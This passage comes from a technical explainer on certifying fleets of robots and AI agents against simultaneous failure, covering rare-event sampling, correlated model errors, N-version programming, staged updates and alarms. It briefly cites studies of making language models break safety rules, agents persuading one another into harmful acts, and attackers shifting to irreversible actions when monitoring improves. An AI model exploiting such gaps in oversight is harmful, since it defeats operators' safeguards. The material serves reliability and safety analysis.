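Suppose the developer has prepared the robots for blackouts and floods, and the city limits the probability of 100 or more stops to 0.0001 per day. The operator has 40 years of records and simulates 500 blackouts and 500 floods.

| | Blackout | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the event in 40 years | 9 | 6 |
| Chance per day | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Upper bound on that chance | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
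| Simulated events in which 100 or more robots stop | 10 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Upper bound on the chance of 100 or more stops in one event | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Combined estimate per day | 0.000012 | 0 |
| Combined upper bound per day | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

The table gives an upper bound for each of the calculation's four uncertain inputs. Each bound holds with 98.75% confidence, so by the union bound all four hold together with at least 95% confidence. The total upper bound is about 0.00006, which is below the city's limit. Almost none of it comes from local failures.

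If the operator ran only 50 simulations of each event and found one bad blackout, the estimate would be the same, but the upper bound would rise to about 0.00023. The operator could not then show that the fleet meets the limit. It cannot obtain another 40 years of records, but it can run more simulations. It should also check whether the old records still apply, since a city may have rebuilt its power grid or flood defences.

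### Sampling very rare failures

If 100 robots stop in only one blackout in 100,000, ordinary simulation needs a great many runs to measure how often this happens. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating a probability of that size to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose 1% of blackouts last more than 12 hours, and 100 or more robots stop in 30% of those. The operator makes half of its 500 simulated blackouts long and sees about 75 failures. Long blackouts are 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each failure gets a weight of 0.02. The estimated probability of failure per blackout is 75 × 0.02 / 500 = 0.003, which is correct.

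The method can fail badly if the operator is wrong about which conditions are dangerous. Suppose 100 robots also stop in one short blackout in 200, so the true probability is about 0.008. If the operator had made 99% of the simulated blackouts long, only five of the 500 would be short. With a probability of 97.5%, none of those five would stop 100 robots, and the estimate would stay near 0.003. Otherwise, a single failure with a weight of 99 would push the estimate to about 0.2. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimates of how often language models produce harmful text. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for finite samples, so the operator can at least judge how uncertain the result is.

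*Subset simulation* reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. For the robots, one could estimate the chance that ten or more stop, then the chance that 30 or more stop given that ten have, and then the chance of 100 given 30. Wang and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 100,000 runs, instead of 10 million, for a probability of one in 100,000. But it needs intermediate steps. If a bad command stops either no robots or all 1,000, runs in which ten stop for other reasons do not help the simulation reach that failure.

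An engineer normally has to write a formula for how close a run is to failure. Wang and colleagues instead learn this measure from labelled examples, which requires that failures differ from normal cases in the model's internal representation. In a test on attempts to make a language model break its safety rules, their estimates of failure probability were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although those values were uncertain by about 28%. Their theoretical guarantee limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, but safety reviewers usually worry more about an estimate that is too low.

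#### Designing for a very small limit

A developer also needs many samples to find a policy that meets a very small limit. The standard scenario approach needs 11,211 samples to choose one number with 99% confidence that it meets a limit of 0.001. Choi and colleagues' proposed method needs only 1,359 because it adds a safety margin to the design. For example, a developer choosing a battery size would sample 1,359 outages and make the battery 1.2 times as large as the longest outage requires.

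The margin can make up for the missing samples only if very long outages become rare in a predictable way. Choi and colleagues assume that the probability density has the form exp(−Q), where Q grows roughly like a power of the outage's length. Normal and exponential distributions fit this form, but power-law distributions, in which extreme outages are much more common, do not. With the same margin, a tail like that of a normal distribution requires 1,359 samples, while an exponential tail requires 3,546.

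The guarantee also holds only in the limit as ε approaches zero, so it does not strictly cover any particular value, such as 0.001. Choi and colleagues tried three design problems, and the solutions stayed below the target failure probability in all of them. They checked this with 10,000/ε new samples, or 10 million when ε is 0.001. Generating that many samples is easy with a formula but not with a simulation of 1,000 robots. The method also requires a mathematical structure that neural network policies generally lack.

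### Certifying a group of agents without assuming independence

Developers often calculate the reliability of a group of AI agents by multiplying the reliabilities of its members, which assumes that they fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) avoids this assumption by using pass-or-fail records from tasks that all the agents worked on to calculate a lower bound on the probability that every agent succeeds.

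The method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. A fuller version adds groups of three.
2. Put a confidence interval around each of these figures.
3. Search every joint distribution that fits the intervals for the one with the lowest chance that all the agents succeed.

The third step is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The only assumption is that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution.

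The bound is loose. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded on 53% of tasks. The method guaranteed only 25% using single agents and pairs, and 41% when it also used groups of three. Most of the gap comes from the small sample. If the measured frequencies were exact, single agents and pairs alone would guarantee 51%. Counting the tasks on which all four succeeded gives a lower bound of about 50%, so an operator that can simulate the whole fleet should count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from pairs.

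The method does not scale directly to a fleet. Its program has 2ᵐ variables for m agents, which is 16 for four agents but about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 robots. It also bounds the chance that no agent fails, which is the wrong quantity for most fleets. A limit on the number of failures among 1,000 robots depends only on the probabilities of the 1,001 possible counts, so a much smaller program would be enough. The bounds derived earlier from the failure correlation are simple cases of such a program.

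Bhardwaj and colleagues also show why fitting a model of dependence can be dangerous. They fitted a Gaussian copula to simulated data from three agents. The copula matched the data for single agents and pairs, but not for all three agents together. (Chen's proof relies on the same gap.) The resulting lower bound should have been correct in 95% of trials, but it was correct in 36% with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. It did worse with more tasks because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

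Operators may also want to check results every day and stop testing once they look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a test that remains valid when operators do this, but it does not shorten the wait. For a limit of 0.0001 per day, even the most aggressive version needs almost 30,000 days without a joint failure.

#### How strongly the agents' failures were related

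In the main experiment, two copies of one language model worked on 6,000 retail and finance tasks, with the first passing its work to the second. Both failed on 36% of tasks, compared with the 15% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Some of this overlap may be because the second copy received bad work from the first, but the failures of copies that worked separately also overlapped heavily. Each copy failed on almost 40% of tasks, so the results do not show how copies behave when failures are rare.

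Bhardwaj and colleagues cite *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) as earlier evidence of correlated failure. It found 3.53 times as many joint errors as independence would predict, but it tested two different conventional classifiers, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, rather than language models or copies of one model. The classifiers were trained to rate the severity of possible network attacks. On 82,332 test records, each was wrong about 19% to 20% of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records instead of the expected 3.8%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.61. On hospital readmissions, the ratio of actual to expected joint errors was only 1.30.

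Operators cannot apply the factor of 3.53 elsewhere, because it depends on how common errors are. For two copies with the same failure probability ε and correlation ρ between their failures, joint failures are 1 + ρ(1 − ε)/ε times as common as under independence. With the same correlation of 0.61 but a failure probability of 0.001, the factor would be about 610.

McDonnell and colleagues tested a system that asks a person to check a case when its two classifiers disagree. The classifiers agreed in 57% of the system's errors. They agreed in 91% of the cases rated less severe than they really were, partly because the system chose the more severe rating in most disagreements. An operator that looks for robots behaving differently from the rest would likewise miss a failure that affects all of them.

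### What the test can miss

#### Scenarios missing from the list

The worked example leaves about 0.00004 per day for scenarios that nobody listed, or one such day in about 68 years. Operating records cannot confirm that these events are this rare. If two years pass without an unlisted event stopping 100 robots, the zero-event rule gives an upper bound of 0.004 per day, about 100 times the allowance. Pooling two years of records from 50 similar cities would lower the bound to about 0.00008, but only for events that occur independently in each city. It would not lower the bound for failures of a cloud service that all the cities use, because the records would still cover only two years of that service's operation.

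An operator can at least check how complete its trigger list has been. After each incident, including those at other companies, it can record whether the cause was already on the list. If several causes were missing, it should set aside a larger allowance for unlisted ones.

#### An error in the simulator

All 500 simulated blackouts use one world model. If the simulator wrongly lets phones work throughout a blackout, every run contains the mistake, and running 5,000 would not help. To include this doubt in the estimate, suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator is so wrong about blackouts that 100 or more robots would stop in every real one. This adds 0.05 × 0.0006 = 0.00003 per day, more than twice the original estimate. The total upper bound rises from 0.00006 to about 0.00012, and the fleet no longer passes.

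The operator therefore learns more by comparing the simulator with reality than by running it more times. The operator can check the simulator's prediction for a past blackout that its builders did not use, or cut the network connection of 50 robots on a quiet night and see whether they behave as predicted. Kaur's analysis explains why a few such tests can be informative. If a bad policy would fail a test 90% of the time and a good one 10%, a single pass multiplies the odds that the policy is good by nine. A passive test with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to shift the odds as much.

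#### Evidence that expires

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificate to the model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement of agents they tested, so a model upgrade invalidates it. If a robot company updates its policy every two weeks, no version has more than 14 days of experience.

A new policy does not change how often blackouts happen, so an operator that estimates frequency and response separately only has to repeat the simulations. It should also repeat them when the fleet grows or the number of remote assistants falls. Each round needs newly drawn blackouts, because a developer who keeps adjusting the policy until it passes the same 500 may end up with robots that can handle only those.

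### A reviewer's checklist

1. Check that the test counts the same failures over the same window as the limit. A test that ignores stops shorter than an hour cannot support a limit on stops longer than ten minutes.
2. Ask how many separate days or simulated events the evidence contains, and ignore the number of copy-days.
3. Find out where the correlation came from, and repeat the calculation with a correlation of 1.
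4. For each shared scenario, ask who recorded its frequency, over what period, and what has changed since.
5. Confirm that the simulation ran the whole fleet at once, with the real numbers of assistants and chargers.
6. Compare the upper bound with the limit, not just the best estimate.
7. If the operator used importance sampling, ask how much of the result comes from the few runs with the largest weights. If it used subset simulation, ask whether the fleet could fail all at once without passing through the intermediate steps.
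8. Ask for a real event whose outcome the simulator predicted correctly, and make sure its builders had not used that event.
9. Look for an allowance for unlisted scenarios and simulator errors, and ask who chose it and why.
10. Write down the policy version, fleet size and staffing that the evidence covers, and the changes that would require a new test.

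## Making simultaneous failure rarer and smaller

An operator whose fleet exceeds its joint limit has five main options. The table starts with those that act most directly on the failures and ends with those that mostly limit the damage.

| Option | Main cost | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| Handle the shared scenario safely | Equipment, training, lost performance | The fallback works for one copy but not for the whole fleet |
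| Cap the number of exposed copies | Idle copies | Copies in separate groups fail within minutes of each other |
| Vary the copies | More versions to build and test, some of them less reliable | Different versions fail in the same simulated events |
| Release updates in stages | Delay, even for urgent fixes | Faults first appear after the last stage |
| Prepare the emergency response | Staff who have little to do on most days | Waits grow quickly in drills |

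### Handling the shared scenario

If the robots can get off the road in a blackout, it no longer counts towards the joint limit, however many robots it reaches. The robots don't have to keep delivering. In the four-scenario example, preparing for the blackout costs 9 cents per robot per day. If that pays for an onboard computer that can finish every delivery without a network, a cheaper one may be enough to get a robot to the kerb.

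Preparation also works well combined with a cap on exposure. Nagaraj and Lee consider a shared shock that reaches a share g of a large fleet, and preventive measures that remove a fraction c of the failures it would cause. The shock's contribution to expected shortfall is then proportional to g(1 − c). In the power-cut fleet, an average of 10% of the robots stop on the worst 1% of days. Preparation that prevents 80% of these stoppages would lower the average to 2%, and also halving the number of exposed robots would lower it to 1%.

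This calculation assumes that preparation works equally well however many robots need it. But if 1,000 robots head for the same 300 loading bays, 700 may end up waiting in the road. The operator can check for this problem by simulating fleets of different sizes. If doubling the fleet more than doubles the number of robots left in the road, the fallback probably depends on something the robots share.

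### Capping exposure

The operator can keep robots indoors when there is a warning. In the earlier example, a flood follows only one warning in five, so staying in prevents the flood failures, but four out of five lost days turn out to be unnecessary.

Blackouts come without warning, so a cap on how many robots they can stop has to be in place all the time. Suppose the city has 11 districts with separate power supplies, and the operator assigns about 91 robots to each. A blackout in one district then stops fewer than 100 robots. If each district has a blackout with probability 0.0006 per day, independently of the others, two districts will have blackouts on the same day about once in 50,000 days. Each robot has to stay in its district all day, because a robot that moves between districts could enter one that has already lost power.

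The drawback is that robots in one district can't help in another. Suppose customers need an average of 900 robots in a busy hour and orders arrive independently. A single fleet of 1,000 runs short in about one busy hour in 2,000, but if the fleet is split into separate districts, each district runs short in about one busy hour in seven.

For software agents, the boundaries have to limit what the agents can pass to one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, each compromised agent compromises β others on average. If β is below 1, the problem dies out. If β is above 1, it can spread to a share S of the fleet, where

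S = 1 − exp(−βS)

For β = 2, S is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups limits the damage to about 8% of the fleet if the problem starts in a single group. An attacker who compromises an agent in every group can still reach 80%, and the boundaries don't contain a faulty update sent to every group.

The boundaries also have to cover ordinary messages, because agents that read each other's text can persuade one another to do something harmful without a technical break-in. Nagaraj and Lee show that, under certain conditions, the β values for the two kinds of spread add. If β is 0.6 for break-ins and 0.7 for persuasion, neither would spread far alone, but their combined β of 1.3 is enough to reach about 42% of the fleet.

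### Randomising across copies

An operator could also randomize which robots are unprepared. Suppose each robot independently leaves the blackout and the flood unhandled with probability 0.07. When either occurs, an average of 70 of the 1,000 robots stop, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 8. The chance that 100 or more stop is about 1 in 4,000 per event.

However, leaving both scenarios unhandled in only 7% of robots loses most of the saving. It saves an average of about 1 cent per robot per day, compared with 14 cents if every robot leaves them unhandled. If the other 93% leave the two local faults unhandled instead, the average saving rises to 5.6 cents, compared with 5 cents if every robot leaves only the local faults unhandled.

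Choosing the unprepared robots deliberately saves slightly more than choosing them at random. The earlier plan, with exactly 95 unprepared robots, saves 5.9 cents. With random choice, the average number of unprepared robots has to be further below 100 to leave room for bad luck. Under the joint limit of 0.0001 per day, each robot can be unprepared with a probability of at most about 0.087, which saves 5.8 cents.

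Randomisation is more useful when nobody can assign roles centrally, for example because different companies run the copies. It also lets each robot draw again every day, so that no street always has the unprepared ones. Redrawing daily is only practical for software settings, since a robot can't change its battery size every morning.

The robots' draws have to be independent. If every robot seeds its random number generator from the same clock reading, they all draw the same result. On average, 7 in 100 blackouts or floods would then stop the whole fleet. The daily probability of this is 0.00007, so the fleet would still meet the joint limit. An operator can check for this by comparing the robots' draws on an ordinary day.

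A language model's usual randomness is a poor substitute. In Chen's measurements, described earlier, repeated answers from one model still had strongly correlated errors.

### Whether different models fail differently

An operator could run several separately built policies instead of randomising one. This resembles *N-version programming*, which Eckhardt and Lee analysed. It takes a vote among separately written programs and works best if they fail independently.

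#### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. After each version had passed 200 random tests, all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

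The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared failures, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

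Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same errors.

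#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several former students objected. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that Knight and Leveson had measured only a "casual programming process". They also cited a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six programs rarely contained identical faults.

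Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. In their own experiment, programs with quite different faults had failed on the same inputs. They added that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments with published failure rates. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method similar to the one in Los Angeles, also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

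The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. A better process may leave fewer faults, as the critics argue, but none of the experiments showed that it makes the remaining failures independent. For a fleet, it also doesn't matter whether the faults are identical, because a stopped robot blocks the street whatever fault stopped it.

Neither side's evidence shows that diversity is useless. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 18 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

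#### The same question for AI

The AI-written programs described earlier, which failed together on 429 inputs, came from a 2026 repeat of this experiment in three programming languages. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more versions written in the same language failed together on 424 to 426 of those inputs, depending on the language. Switching languages therefore hardly helped, but voting did. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the average number of failures fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a vote of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

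The choice of model matters more than the language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

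Better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

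Reducing the correlation between models' errors may prevent few joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

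Gorbett and colleagues explain this with the formula for joint failures used earlier, p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each model's error rate. Lowering the correlation, ρ, reduces only the second term. The models were wrong on about a fifth of false statements, so even independent errors would often have coincided.

The same formula gives a more hopeful result for rare failures. If two models each fail with probability 0.001 per day, independent failures coincide about once in a million days, so nearly all joint failures come from the correlation. Lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the probability of a joint failure from 0.00036 to 0.00026. It is unknown whether using different model families lowers correlation this much when failures are rare. Confirming that two such models fail independently would also be very hard, because by the zero-event rule, ruling out a joint failure rate above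 one in a million per day takes about 3 million days without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

#### What a second model does to the failure count

Most of these studies concern votes, whereas each robot in a varied fleet follows its own model. Suppose 500 robots run model A and 500 run model B. Each model fails with probability 0.001 per day, and when it fails, all its robots fail. The correlation between the two models' failures is 0.26.

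| Robots that stop in one day | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 0.001 | 0.00174 |
| All 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00026 |

The second model makes fleet-wide stops rarer but large stops more common. If the city can cope with at most 99 stopped robots, the two-model fleet is worse. The operator would need 11 models to keep each group below 100, and even then two models failing together would exceed the limit. Each model also needs its own testing, and a less reliable one raises the average failure rate.

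Alternatively, every robot could run three models and follow the majority. That would make each robot more reliable, but all the robots would still share the same three models. A scenario that causes two of them to fail would stop the whole fleet.

#### Separate evidence

Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same wrong information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated groups of three reviewers in which two approvals are enough to authorise an action, such as deleting a database. It gave the reviewers faulty evidence about unsafe actions.

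| Simulated reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% |

These reviewers were random-number generators with preset error rates, not language models. Changing the model made almost no difference because the simulation assumed that faulty evidence misleads every kind of reviewer about equally. The results therefore illustrate the argument but don't measure how real models behave. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

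They show mathematically, without relying on the simulation, that adding reviewers cannot make a group more resistant to faulty evidence if the number of required approvals stays the same. If two approvals are required, five reviewers form more pairs than three do, so there are more chances that some pair has seen the same bad evidence.

For the thousand accounting agents, separate evidence could mean checking a supplier's new bank details against a register as well as the email. Separate evidence also makes problems easier to notice. In the simulation, when one source was faulty, reviewers with separate evidence disagreed 91% of the time, compared with 26% for reviewers with shared evidence. An operator could use such disagreements as an early warning.

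### The regulator's dilemma

Making each copy as safe as possible can make joint failure more likely. Nicholas Beale and colleagues described this conflict for banks in a 2011 paper, *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many assets, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they fail together.

An example with two banks, two assets and invented numbers shows how this works. Each asset independently loses 30% of its value with probability 0.09, loses 80% with probability 0.01, and otherwise loses nothing. A bank fails if it loses more than 25% of its money.

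| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks split their money equally |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

A bank that splits its money equally between two assets survives a 30% fall in one of them, because it loses only 15% overall. If both banks do this, an 80% fall in either asset costs each bank at least 40%, and both fail. A regulator who looks at one bank at a time would prefer the split, but one who looks at the whole system would prefer that the banks hold different assets if two failures together do more than ten times as much harm as one.

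A per-copy limit can create the same conflict. If one phone network is slightly more reliable than another, each robot is safest using the better one, but if they all use it, a single outage stops them all. The conflict disappears if every robot can use both networks and needs only one to work. In the banking example, by contrast, a large loss in either asset is enough to ruin a bank that holds both.

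### Agents that react to one another

Even a fleet in which every agent runs a different model can have common risk. In the model described earlier, in which each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own, Nagaraj and Lee let λ rise under stress, for example because agents with little time or poor evidence are quicker to follow the others. The agents have no model, tool or direct shock in common. If each would do an average harm of μ by itself, the average in a large fleet approaches

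μ / (1 − λ)

Suppose μ is 1 and λ is 0.2 on ordinary days and 0.8 on the most stressful 1% of days. The average harm is then 1.25 on ordinary days and 5 on stressful ones. Adding more agents does not reduce this difference, because they all follow one another more closely on the same days.

Using different models would not solve this problem. Nagaraj and Lee propose designing agents so that they don't defer more under stress, or dividing them into groups that interact only internally and face stress at different times. With ten such groups in the example, the average harm on the worst 1% of days falls from 5 to about 1.8. The groups have to be independent, so dividing the agents does not help if one market crash puts all ten groups under stress on the same day.

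The result is a theorem about a simple model, and Nagaraj and Lee have not measured λ in real agents. An operator could estimate λ by giving agents the same case with and without other agents' answers, both with plenty of time and under a tight deadline. If agents switch to match the others much more often under the deadline, the fleet may have this problem.

### Staging updates

Suppose the operator installs a new policy on 50 robots, watches them for a week, and then updates the rest.

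If each robot normally stops with probability 0.001 per day, a first group of 50 robots would average about 0.35 stops in a week. A fault that raises the probability to 0.01 would increase the average to about 3.5. Halting the update after three stops would catch the fault about 68% of the time and halt a good update about 0.6% of the time. A larger first group or a longer wait would catch more faults, but a group of 100 or more could exceed the joint limit on its own.

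Staging is much less effective against faults that need a shared trigger. A blackout with a daily probability of 0.0006 has only a 0.4% chance of occurring during the trial week. If the new policy handles blackouts badly, the 50 robots will probably show no sign of it. The operator should therefore run the new policy through simulated blackouts before the first stage.

Faults can also appear too late for a staged rollout to catch them. If an update contains a security certificate that expires after 30 days, every stage goes well and then all the robots fail together. Setting the clocks forward on a few test robots can reveal such faults. The first group to get the update also has to be typical of the fleet, since 50 robots in a quiet suburb won't encounter the problems of the city centre.

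Waiting can be dangerous when the update fixes a known weakness. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone attacks the unpatched robots, a week's delay exposes 950 of them to a 30% chance of attack. If the patch has only a 1% chance of stopping the fleet, releasing it immediately is safer. Either way, each robot should store the previous version, because an update that breaks the network connection would also prevent the robot from downloading a repair.

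### Preparing the emergency response

#### Sizing the assistance

Suppose the fleet normally makes 100 requests for help an hour, and each takes a remote assistant two minutes. That is 200 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep about 3.3 people busy, so the operator needs at least four assistants and preferably a few more. According to a standard formula for telephone queues, with four assistants about two thirds of requests have to wait, and the average wait over all requests is about two minutes. With six, about one request in seven has to wait, and the average falls to about seven seconds.

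Suppose an emergency raises demand to 10,000 requests an hour, with each of the 1,000 robots asking for help once every four minutes of driving. The same calculation then gives about 333 assistants. Even with that many, about a third of the robots would be standing still at any moment while someone helps them. With fewer assistants, most of the fleet would soon stop.

| Assistants | Requests answered per hour | Robots driving | Robots standing still |
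|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 10,000 | 667 | 333 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 10 | 300 | 20 | 980 |

Few operators can keep more than 300 people on call for an emergency that may come once in several years. Reducing requests is usually cheaper. A robot could pull over after waiting for two minutes, or one assistant could give the same instruction to every robot in an area. But a wrong instruction would affect all those robots at once, so a second person should check it first.

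During the San Francisco blackout, the remote assistants and the emergency hotline were both overloaded. An operator should therefore plan capacity for each separately and test both in a drill that produces as many requests as a real emergency. If waits grow much faster than the number of requests, the system is close to its limit.

#### Alarms on the failure count

An alarm that counts failures can detect a common cause before anyone knows what it is. If local faults stop an average of one robot a day, three or more will stop in the same hour only about once in ten years, so an alarm set at three stops an hour would rarely go off by mistake. The alarm should not depend only on the robots' own reports, since a network failure could block them.

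The alarm helps less when failures arrive faster. Suppose a fault stops ten robots a minute. The third robot stops within 20 seconds. If staff then need ten minutes to get the others off the road, about 100 will have stopped. An automatic response that takes one minute would keep the number to about 13. If a bad command stops all 1,000 robots within a second, the alarm can only call the recovery crew sooner.

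The response also has to be safe for the whole fleet. If the alarm makes every robot stop where it is, a false alarm causes a fleet-wide failure. A better first step is to hold back robots that have not yet left the depot, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false.

As we saw earlier in Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitoring cannot replace prevention when nobody can intercept an action. If 600 accounting agents pay a thief's account in one morning and the thief moves the money on at once, an alarm after the third complaint comes too late to reverse the loss.

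The operator can sometimes make interception possible by delaying an action. If every first payment to a new account waits 24 hours, staff have time to cancel it, though these payments take longer. Nagaraj and Lee also find that when an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, better detection shifts that effort towards irreversible actions. An operator that improves its alarms should therefore check which irreversible actions its agents can still take, and delay or remove as many of them as it can.
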